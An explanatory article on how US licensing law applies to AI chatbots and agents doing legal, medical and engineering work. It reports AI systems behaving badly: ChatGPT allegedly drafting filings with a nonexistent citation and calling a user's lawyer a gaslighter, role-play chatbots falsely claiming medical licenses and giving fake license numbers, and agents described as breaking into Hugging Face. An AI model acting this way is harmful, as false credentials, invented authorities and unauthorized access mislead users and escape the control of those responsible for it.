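# How licensing and permitting rules treat AI agents that do regulated professional work

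## What does a professional license control, and where does an AI agent fit?

A professional license is a government's permission for a named person or firm to do work the law otherwise forbids. Every American state licenses doctors and lawyers. States differ on other occupations; Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but Wisconsin does not. Legislators wrote these laws with people in mind, who can sit an exam, answer a complaint and, at worst, lose their livelihood. AI agents can now do parts of the same work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy, as well as giving answers. It has no livelihood to lose, and whether anyone needs a license for what it does depends on the state, the profession and sometimes the specific act.

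### What the license does

A licensee, the person or firm that holds a license, must first qualify for it. A future physician, for example, finishes an accredited degree, passes national exams and then trains under supervision. Supervision is a licensee's legal duty to direct and check work done by someone or something without the license. The license permits a defined set of acts, called the scope of practice. Scopes overlap, and professions fight over their boundaries. The law professor Rebecca Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that in Tennessee a nurse practitioner must work under a physician's supervision, and that the boards that regulate the professions decide how intense that supervision is and how many nurses one physician may oversee. Anyone who does reserved acts without a license engages in unlicensed practice, which lawyers call the unauthorized practice of law, or UPL, in their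 own field.

A professional license comes with duties, including continuing education, ethical standards, and obligations to the client or patient. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, addressed to professional regulators, contrasts this with AI systems, which have few such duties. A license can also be revoked. According to a comparison of human and AI licensing by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a medical board can investigate a complaint, fine the doctor, order retraining, and suspend or revoke the license, and its actions are recorded in a national data bank.

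### Titles, work and products

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) separates rules that protect a title from rules that protect the work. A license protects both. State certification protects only the title, so a person without it may do the same work under a different title. Registration restricts the work instead. People must put their name and address on a state list before they start, but they don't have to show proof of training. Credential names don't always match these categories. For example, a "certified nurse aide" in a nursing home needs the credential to do the job, so the association treats it as a license.

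The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to the use of nursing titles* (2025) bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from using titles such as Advanced Practice Registered Nurse. The governor signed the bill on June 24, 2025, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor. This title rule governs what a company may call its agent, but the rules on practice determine whether the agent may do a nurse's work.

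Nebraska's code, which the governors' association quotes, has a test for when a state should go further and reserve work for license holders. Licensing suits an occupation if it can do the public real harm, its practitioners work independently without close supervision, its tasks are easy to define and distinguish from those of other professions, and ordinary people mostly do not do those tasks for themselves. The harm criterion applies equally to an AI agent, since a wrong prescription does the same harm whoever writes it. The supervision criterion seems to give less reason to license an agent, at least if somebody reads the logs, because a company can log every step its agent takes and no hospital can do that with a doctor.

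A permit, unlike a license, is government approval for a particular product, service or activity to operate. A taxi driver holds a license, for example, while a driverless taxi service operates under a permit. In medicine, states license doctors and oversee their judgment, while the federal government regulates the products they use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices, including software with a medical function, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine, as LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Clinician's Veto*.

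An AI agent that prescribes is a product that also does a clinician's work. FDA guidance from January 2026 brought autonomous agent software under the agency's authority, but LaRocco and colleagues reported that June that the FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, sees such an agent mainly as a product, because a company sells it for profit and it can affect more people in one day than any clinician could (Nonalgorithmic, *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026).

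### Who decides, and for how many workers

The US Supreme Court upheld the states' power to license doctors in *Dent v. West Virginia* in 1889, and licensing has remained mostly a state matter. For each profession, the legislature passes a practice act that sets the entry requirements and the scope of practice. A licensing board then admits and disciplines licensees, or advises the agency that does. Most members of most boards come from the profession itself. They are full-time doctors or hairdressers who, in Allensworth's description, take a couple of days off a year to "moonlight as their own regulators." There are around 300 licensed professions and 2,000 boards, according to Freakonomics Radio. In law, by contrast, the state's supreme court usually controls who may practice and who loses the right to, and a state bar often does the daily work.

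A company that offers one agent nationwide therefore faces dozens of regulators in each profession. Congress could override the state rules with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, but there is no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI, and states are passing their own laws. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

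In 2025, about 35 million people in the United States held a license, or 21.6% of the 163.5 million employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. (The average excludes October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.) Adding people who hold only a private certificate raises the share to 24.0%, close to the one-in-four figure sometimes cited. For AI, the differences between occupations matter more than the average. Among health practitioners and technicians, 71.3% held a license, as did 59.8% of people in legal occupations, a group that includes paralegals, but only 6.4% of those in computer and mathematical work. Licensing law is therefore an immediate issue for an agent that drafts wills or adjusts insulin, but hardly one for an agent that writes software.

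### Two accounts of why licensing exists

The official reason for licensing is to protect the public. Patients cannot judge a diagnosis before they pay for it, and often cannot afterwards, while good practitioners have no easy way to prove that they are good. If customers pay only for average quality, nobody has much reason to train beyond it. In theory, a compulsory standard fixes that. The best evidence that it has done so in practice comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) compares American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. Maternal mortality fell by 7% to 8% where the law required midwives to hold a license, and infant mortality may have fallen slightly. The paper describes this as the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health. However, the data are about a century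 old, from a time when an unlicensed midwife could have had very little training.

The rival account is that licensing protects the people who already have licenses. Limiting entry raises their pay, and license holders sit on the licensing boards. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They compared states where a large share of an occupation's workers hold a license with states where few do, adjusting for what is typical of each state and occupation. Moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed work more, which offset 80% of the price increase, but the occupation's total value to workers and customers still fell by about 12%.

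Workers bore some 70% of that loss. Higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training. People already in the trade often get the license without the training, so the loss falls on newcomers. Licensing can therefore still be a racket that benefits incumbents, and Kleiner and Soltas note that this pattern fits with incumbents' tendency to support licensing.

Kleiner and Soltas's main result doesn't cover doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses both, leaving no unlicensed states for comparison. When they extend their estimates to such occupations, licensing raises what customers will pay by half and comes out as a net benefit. Extrapolating from dental assistants to surgeons is a long stretch, but it does mean that the 12% loss can't simply be applied to medicine, where most of the argument about AI agents is taking place.

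For her book *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth sat through hundreds of hours of licensing board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. Tennessee's board for alarm-system contractors was ten times more likely to act on a case of unlicensed practice than on a complaint about quality or safety. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she recalled that the board also pursued a programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals, because it considered this installing alarms. He could not wait months for a license and competitors caught up, which he said ended his business. This is only one board in one state, and not the most important one. Allensworth does not want to abolish licensing for medicine or law, and thinks it makes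 sense where a job is dangerous and requires professional judgment.

Both accounts can be true of the same rule. Allensworth points out that when a chatbot drafts a contract, the client may get bad advice and lawyers may lose a fee. A board that objects will cite the risk to clients whichever of the two is its real concern, so an outsider can learn little from the objection alone about whether the agent is safe.

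### From reference tool to agent

Prescription renewal is a routine task that shows what changes when an AI agent does the work. A refill uses an existing authorization, but a renewal needs a new one. As Tanner explains, the new authorization must generally come from a licensed prescriber, and pharmacists typically cannot give it themselves.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure tablets have run out. A doctor might use a database to check whether two drugs interact, but would still ask how the patient has been, look at the last blood test, decide whether the dose still fits, and sign the prescription. An AI agent could conduct the visit itself. It would take the request from the patient, ask about side effects and new medicines, check the prescription history, and compare the answers with a protocol. It would then renew the prescription and send it to the pharmacy, refuse, or pass the case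 to a human.

When a prescription is renewed, the law reserves to the prescriber the judgment that it is still right, which is harder than the paperwork. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, gave Newsweek the example of an abnormal lab value that calls for a change to the medication.

Some lawmakers now base their rules for AI on that decision. Under California's SB 903, an AI system may score a screening questionnaire but may not decide what the score means. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that Utah's AI office published on November 24, 2026. The draft sorts clinical systems by what they do before a clinician decides. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider has decided. A directive system acts before the provider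 reviews the case, but only as an approved protocol allows. An "integrated autonomous" system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review by a clinician.

The same software can move from one class to another with no change to its code. In Utah's renewal pilot with the company Doctronic, a licensed practitioner still authorized every request as of early November, so the agent's output was in effect a recommendation. If no practitioner had to authorize it, the same output would be a prescription.

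### Four legal positions

An agent that does such work can relate to licensing law in four ways. In the simplest, no license covers its work. This is lawful if anyone may do the act, such as explaining what a drug is for, but it is unlicensed practice if the act is reserved for license holders. In that case, it is hard to identify the offender. A person who drafted contracts for others without a license might get a cease-and-desist letter from the bar. When ChatGPT drafts one, Allensworth asks, is the culprit the user who typed the prompt, or OpenAI? Plaintiffs have started to raise such questions in court.

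An AI agent can also work under a human's license. The licensee supervises the agent and formally approves its work, accepting responsibility for it. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes that patients still need a licensed physician to prescribe and builders still need a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, although AI produces more and more of the work these professionals sign. Lovén complains that licensing rules have no terms for what the signature certifies in such cases.

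A state can also lift the rule. In a regulatory sandbox, it suspends named rules for a company for a limited time and under monitoring, as Utah did for its prescription trials. A non-prosecution policy has nearly the same effect, because the regulator states publicly that it will generally not bring cases against providers who meet set conditions. Neither makes the agent a licensee, and the old prohibition applies again if the waiver lapses or the regulator withdraws its policy.

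The remaining option is to license the agent itself, which so far exists mainly in proposals. H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The agent would therefore need both a practitioner's permission and a product's approval. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state law that would license the company delivering care through AI. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, and two co-authors want a federal license with exams, a supervised trial period and a narrow scope. In an example Bergman gave Penn LDI, a licensed agent might take histories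 and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The American Medical Association rejects the whole idea, stating in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot be.

One agent can be in several of these positions at once. A prescription-renewal system might run under a waiver in Utah and under a doctor's license in a neighboring state, where the doctor approves each request. In both states, it could answer general questions about the same tablets without a license.

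## Is a chatbot that gives professional advice practicing without a license?

Anyone may explain what bankruptcy is or what a blood pressure tablet does. The law on unlicensed practice covers people who apply that knowledge to another person's case. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), a nonlawyer may give general legal information, but only a licensed attorney may apply legal principles to a particular person's situation. The rules vary by state and usually restrict both advising someone and drafting court papers for them.

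Suppose a couple in Ohio has fallen behind on the mortgage and asks which papers to file in court, an example Escher and colleagues take from a real case. A list of the defenses homeowners can usually raise is information, but telling the couple which one to file in their circumstances, supplying the wording, or naming a court decision for them to cite is advice. A self-help book gives only the list because its author doesn't know the couple's circumstances. A chatbot has those facts from the conversation, but the answer the couple most wants is advice that the law reserves for licensed lawyers.

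Older chatbots tended to avoid giving specific legal advice. Asked whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, GPT-3.5 first said it was not a lawyer and then offered general information. Given the same question in 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro assumed the user was in California and answered that the employer would very likely treat it as an immediate resignation.

Medical licensing law makes a similar distinction, but posing as a doctor can also be an offense. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, for example, forbids unlicensed people from practicing medicine or offering to practice it.

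### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The leading test of whether these rules apply to a chatbot is a suit that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026. The suit grew out of a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre, who had coverage through her employer, Nippon Express USA. She sued the insurer when it stopped her benefits, and they settled in January 2024. She gave up all related claims, and the court permanently dismissed her case.

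A year later she had second thoughts. Her lawyer told her that nobody could reopen the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and, on January 22, 2025, filed a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says ChatGPT drafted the motion. One of the motion's arguments was that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. Three weeks later the judge denied the motion, finding that second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen the case.

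Press accounts differ on how many filings followed. By the insurer's count, Dela Torre filed another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the old case. In March 2025 she added the insurer to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. The insurer listed one docket entry in both of those groups, so the total is 57 in the second case and 87 across both cases. One filing cited a decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist. When the insurer asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, ChatGPT produced a summary with the same false citation.

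Nippon Life Insurance Company of America infers that ChatGPT wrote the papers, partly because of their phrasing and their scales-of-justice icons, which also appear in ChatGPT's answers. Dela Torre described ChatGPT as a tool for people without a lawyer. The insurer argues that she could not have filed so much without ChatGPT, and puts its costs at about $300,000. It wants that sum back, plus $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI practiced law without a license, and an order that OpenAI stop doing so in Illinois. It also sues OpenAI for interfering with the settlement contract and for abetting an abuse of the courts.

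On the facts alleged, ChatGPT's advice goes well beyond what an unlicensed person may give. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) concludes that if a human had done the same, it would probably have been unlicensed practice. The paper applies a test from *Togstad v. Vesely*, a Minnesota malpractice case. The test is whether someone sought and received legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The Minnesota court was deciding a different question, namely when a lawyer takes on a client. But the Illinois definition of legal practice is broad enough to cover ChatGPT's conduct without *Togstad*, since it includes preparing pleadings and "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

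### Who is the "person"?

The insurer invoked the Illinois Attorney Act, which provides that "no person" may practice law without a license. On May 15, 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a person and works without any legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so, and that any bad arguments she made were for the judge in her own cases to deal with.

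The first part of this defense is weaker than it sounds. The insurer is suing OpenAI, a company, and Illinois courts have enforced these rules against organizations before. The definition of legal practice the insurer relies on comes from a 1933 case against a taxpayers' association. Escher and colleagues also point out that whether something counts as unlicensed practice usually depends on the service someone receives, whatever the medium.

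OpenAI's better argument is that Dela Torre did the legal work herself, using ChatGPT as a tool, much as people use the books of legal forms that publishers have long sold. No one at OpenAI considered her settlement. But the reader of a form book has to decide which form fits, while the insurer says ChatGPT chose the arguments and wrote them up using her facts. A New York bill would avoid this dispute by making the test whether the answer would be unlicensed practice if a human had given it.

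Illinois also has a statute aimed at companies, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls it the obvious fit, but the insurer did not plead it. If the judge dismisses the licensing claim because the Attorney Act's "person" does not cover software or the company behind it, another plaintiff could still sue on much the same facts under the 1917 act.

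Kalish also accuses OpenAI of trying to benefit from two conflicting claims, that ChatGPT widens access to justice and that it only predicts words and cannot know anything about the law. The two claims can both be true, since a book of legal forms helps people without having any understanding of the law. But the more OpenAI praises what ChatGPT can do for people without a lawyer, the more ChatGPT sounds like a legal service.

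Much of the briefing concerns what ChatGPT or OpenAI knew and intended. In reply to OpenAI's motion, the insurer argues that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors chats. The insurer cites scholars who find in AI agents the persistence and adaptation that law treats as signs of intent. OpenAI counters that the question is whether the AI desired the result. The insurer later pointed to OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that account, the company described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

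This matters most for the claim of interference with a contract, which requires intent. It seems to matter less for the licensing claim, because the passage the insurer quotes from the Attorney Act forbids the practice without mentioning intent. *Designed to Cross* (2026), a commentary on the Stanford Law School blog, treats product design as the real failure. As of October 9, 2026, the case was still pending.

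### Claiming to be licensed

A regulator can avoid some of these problems if the chatbot claims to hold a license. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create chatbot characters and talk to ones made by others. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry," and picked a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April.

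The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania license, and gave a license number, PS306189, that is not valid for practicing medicine in the state.

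Pennsylvania wants an injunction rather than damages, and its medical practice law allows one without proof that anybody was harmed. In its petition, the state treats the company as the one practicing medicine because it allowed the character, Emilie, to hold itself out as a doctor. This is a bold step because users create the characters, and the law's definition of unauthorized practice refers to a "person," as the Illinois statute does. But a court could forbid the false claims to credentials without deciding whether the conversation itself was psychiatry. The case was still undecided in early June 2026.

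That month, White (2026) reported a similar test in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose*, an article for the news organization Spotlight PA. Characters on five other sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. The Replika character at first declined to give advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider, but it gave a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions. A ban on false credentials would therefore have a large effect on role-playing apps but very little on the general chatbots that most people ask for medical advice.

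The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did not need licensing law to bring a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." In September 2024, the agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work and had not retained attorneys to check it. The final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC had to show only that the company's claims were deceptive, not that it had practiced law. By the same logic, a company that makes no such claims faces little risk of this kind of case, however much legal advice its chatbot gives.

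### Suits over medical advice

People have also sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT's medical advice, and some of them invoke licensing law. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California after her death, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

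A tapering schedule is one of the clearest examples of work reserved for licensed professionals, because it gives one patient doses and dates for a drug that is dangerous to stop. However, the licensing claim is not enough to win such a suit. The parents must still show that the schedule caused their daughter's death, and a bad schedule would have been unsafe even if a licensed doctor had written it.

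### How often chatbots cross the line

Many people who represent themselves in court use AI to write their filings, and Dela Torre is an extreme example. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by self-represented litigants. Escher and colleagues built a test called UPLBench to measure how often chatbots do work that judges have reserved for lawyers. They based it on 65 decisions about unlicensed practice from 33 state and federal courts, covering immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

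One test item came from the decision in the Ohio couple's case. A foreclosure company had charged the couple $995, drafted a court filing and told them to file it themselves. It later accepted a permanent ban on giving legal advice in the state. The researchers rewrote the facts as a short account in the couple's own voice, changing names and other details so that a chatbot could not simply recall the case. They first asked which documents to file, then asked for help writing them, and finally asked for authorities to cite. The scoring guide for each question was based on the judge's reasoning. The researchers stated where the user lived in only half the conversations.

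The researchers ran every item three times on 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, which produced 26,910 responses. Another AI model classified 58.4% of the responses as containing work reserved for lawyers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate, at 20.3%, and DeepSeek R1 had the highest, at 88.5%. OpenAI's models averaged 76.1%. Even in immigration, where a mistake can lead to deportation, the rate was 52%.

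Newer models gave legal advice significantly more often (p = 0.0038). They also seemed to refer users to lawyers less often, but this trend was weaker and could be chance (p = 0.077). Across all responses, 81.0% suggested a lawyer or legal aid organization, and 61.5% firmly recommended one. After the first question, 22 of the 23 models referred users less often. Stating a location made advice slightly more likely, by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

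Escher and colleagues suspect that company policy is part of the reason. Under Anthropic's published principles in 2023, its model Claude was supposed to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave reserved advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. But Haiku was the default for free users and Fable was the top paid model, so policy isn't the only difference between them.

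The time trend has a similar weakness. All the models released before August 2025 have openly downloadable weights and come from Meta, Google or DeepSeek. OpenAI's models, which have high rates, and all the closed commercial models appear only at the end of the series. The researchers had a good reason for this, since companies withdraw old closed models while open ones remain available. But some of the apparent rise could reflect changes in which companies' models were sampled.

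#### What the attorneys found

Four attorneys, one in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury, each read ten of the conversations. They worried more about the questions chatbots did not ask than about invented citations, which lawyers usually complain about. For instance, clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious after a car accident, but the chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries. When a homeowner asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models recommended steps such as bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have asked about the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, perhaps by giving the owner time to sell the house for more.

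Some advice was dangerous in itself. One chatbot recommended threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state regulator, which an attorney warned might count as extortion. Others gave incomplete lists of the forms needed for an immigration application. One asked an immigrant about arrests and overstayed visas, although what the user typed was not protected the way conversations with a lawyer are. The attorneys did like some things, such as lists of resources and encouragement to seek help.

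#### What the numbers can support

The researchers wrote their questions to ask for exactly the work that judges had forbidden, so the 58.4% is closer to a rate of compliance with improper requests. It does not measure the share of real legal conversations in which a chatbot breaks the rules. The researchers also tested the models directly, without all the safeguards that companies may add to their apps.

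The labels are approximate. On a test set of 102 responses, the two researchers who wrote the questions agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the labeling model's answers matched theirs less closely (0.62 and 0.59). The model labeled a response as reserved work if any part of it was, even if it carried a disclaimer. This may overcount reserved work in Texas, where the statute exempts software with a suitable disclaimer.

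Escher and colleagues show convincingly that chatbots often do work for which courts have punished nonlawyers. But their conclusion that violations are "rampant" assumes the answer to the question in the Nippon Life case, because all 65 decisions concerned humans or their businesses. The researchers concede that courts may treat AI differently.

It is less clear whether that leaves people worse off. The attorneys had no advice from human lawyers for comparison, and many people who ask a chatbot about foreclosure would otherwise have no help. The researchers cite evidence that litigants who draft with AI do worse in court, but those litigants may have had weaker cases to begin with. They also cite older research in which most enforcement officials saw few serious consumer injuries from unlicensed practice in a given year, and lawyers complained more often than clients did.

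### Is advice protected speech?

Even if a court finds that a company's chatbot practices law, the company could argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's advice as speech. The Supreme Court strengthened that argument in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge to California's rule that pregnancy centers post certain notices. The Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a category with weaker protection. But it left states free to regulate professional conduct even if that incidentally restricts speech, and lawyers have since argued about whether advice is speech or conduct.

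*Upsolve v. James* is the closest case to a chatbot that helps people without a lawyer. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers without law licenses to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection suits on a simple state form. In 2022 a federal judge barred the state from prosecuting them for practicing law without a license, holding that their advice was speech and that the state's reasons for restricting it did not meet the strictest constitutional test. An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that the licensing rule restricted speech, but found that the rule did not depend on the content of the speech and so had to meet only an intermediate test. Under that test, a state must show that its rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

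In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* by a vote of 8–1. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court held that the ban, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have applied stricter scrutiny. States can therefore no longer expect a rule to avoid serious review just because the speaker is a professional and the words are treatment.

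*Chiles* is of limited use to a chatbot company because the Colorado law in that case favored one viewpoint. It let counselors support a young client's gender transition but not try to talk the client out of it. An ordinary licensing rule is neutral between viewpoints. For example, it bars a nonlawyer from advising a debtor whether to settle or fight. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. If courts apply the intermediate test to such rules, evidence of harm will matter. UPLBench could help a state provide that evidence, while the scarcity of reported injuries would help the company.

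A free-speech defense also raises the question of whose speech a chatbot's output is. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech at all. OpenAI's position in Illinois, that its chatbot is a tool without knowledge, also makes it awkward for the company to claim a speaker's rights for the chatbot, although it could rely instead on users' right to receive information.

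False advertising gets no such protection, so an order like the one against DoNotPay is easy to defend. Emilie's license number is a harder case, because Pennsylvania can call it a lie to a patient, while the company can answer that anyone who opens a role-playing app knows the doctor is made up.

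## Can an AI agent work under a human professional's license?

A company can avoid most of these disputes by putting a licensed professional between its agent and the customer. Professionals have long delegated work to people without their license, such as paralegals, medical assistants and junior engineers, and each profession has rules for doing so. In general, a licensee may also use an AI agent, as long as the licensee supervises it and takes responsibility for the result. The professions differ on how closely the licensee must check its work, and some rules assume that the assistant is a person.

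### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most states adopt with changes. Under Rule 5.1, partners and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 requires similar efforts with nonlawyers, to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. Rule 5.5 forbids helping anyone practice law without a license, but its commentary lets lawyers delegate to paralegals if they supervise the work and remain responsible for it.

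Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), these duties apply to generative AI, and how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't have to reread every contract in a larger set.

That opinion deals mainly with tools that produce text. State bars have since addressed agents, and they disagree about whom or what the lawyer is supervising. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) treats AI as a nonlawyer assistant, like a paralegal. It describes an agent that detects a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client and puts the deadline in the calendar, all without a lawyer's involvement. The bar tells lawyers to set a documented human checkpoint before an agent acts on a client's matter, to list in writing what the agent may do on its own,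 and to audit its logs. The first two instructions partly conflict, because requiring a checkpoint before every action would leave nothing for the agent to do on its own.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) allows lawyers to use agents for client intake. It applies Rule 5.3, which covers nonlawyer assistants, to the company that supplies the chatbot and not to the agent itself, as NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out. The opinion warns that an agent told to sign up clients might send someone an engagement letter without asking the lawyer. In Oregon, a person who reasonably believes they have a lawyer may be a client, so the letter could create duties the lawyer never meant to take on. The bar calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for autonomous actions. For ordinary intake conversations,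 it recommends prompt review afterward, some of which trained staff may do.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases the duty to supervise agents on the lawyer's own duty of competence. That duty applies whatever the lawyer uses, so the guidance avoids the question of whether an agent is an assistant. Lawyers must review and approve all outputs, decisions, advice and filings, and may not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself.

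California is still revising its binding rules for lawyers. In March 2026, a state bar committee proposed a comment to the competence rule that would have lawyers independently review and verify any AI output. Under the June version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would instead exercise professional judgment about "all aspects" of the use of AI and verify legal citations. The difference could matter a lot for an agent that produces hundreds of intermediate results while preparing one document. The lawyer Jonathan Morris still found the new wording too broad and, in *Supplemental Public Comment* (2026), asked the committee to limit it to material matters, match the depth of review to the risk, and add an approval framework for agents. The state supreme court had asked for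 the rules to address agents, but the draft never used the term "agentic AI," according to the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a July meeting on ethics rules includes recommendations from a Colorado Bar Association task force. The task force warns that an agent with access to a firm's accounts can appear to speak for the firm, and it recommends limited access, human approval gates and logging. For tools that help people without a lawyer, the review would depend on what the tool does. An attorney would review court forms before filing, but for a chatbot giving general legal information, attorneys would maintain the content and someone would audit a sample of its answers.

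All of this is advice or proposed rules. Disciplinary cases have not yet shown how much bars will let an agent do without supervision.

### Doctors

States also let doctors delegate. In Texas, a physician may delegate a medical act to "a qualified and properly trained person" if a reasonable physician would consider it safe. The physician remains responsible for what that person does. An AI agent doesn't fit this wording. A doctor can still use one, but it is legally safer to treat its output as a recommendation and make the final decision personally.

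Hospitals mostly use AI agents this way already. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. They concluded that health care agents marketed as autonomous operate under near-total human oversight. LaRocco and colleagues knew of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm used lab results to prescribe an immune-suppressing drug, and a physician could veto the prescription.

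Many states also restrict the corporate practice of medicine, barring companies that doctors don't own from practicing medicine or controlling clinical decisions. An AI company in such a state can't hire a doctor and order her to approve whatever its agent proposes. The usual solution is to create two companies. Doctors own the practice, which sees the patients, and investors own a management company that sells the practice technology, billing and marketing. Medical, dental and veterinary practices have used this structure for three decades, according to a working draft in the Colorado Supreme Court committee's papers. The doctor formally keeps the clinical decision, but a management company that supplies the agent and sets how many cases she must clear in an hour has a lot of influence over how carefully she decides.

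### Engineers, accountants and brokers

Engineers approve plans by sealing them. Under the model law written by the national council of state engineering boards, an engineer may seal only work done under her "responsible charge," meaning direct control and personal supervision. The model wording for architects, which several states have adopted, is stricter. An architect who only reviews and corrects drawings after others have finished them has not had enough control to seal them, because she did not know the work in detail while it was being prepared. If a state applied this rule to AI, an architect could seal an agent's plans only if she had directed the agent as it prepared them, however carefully she checked the finished set.

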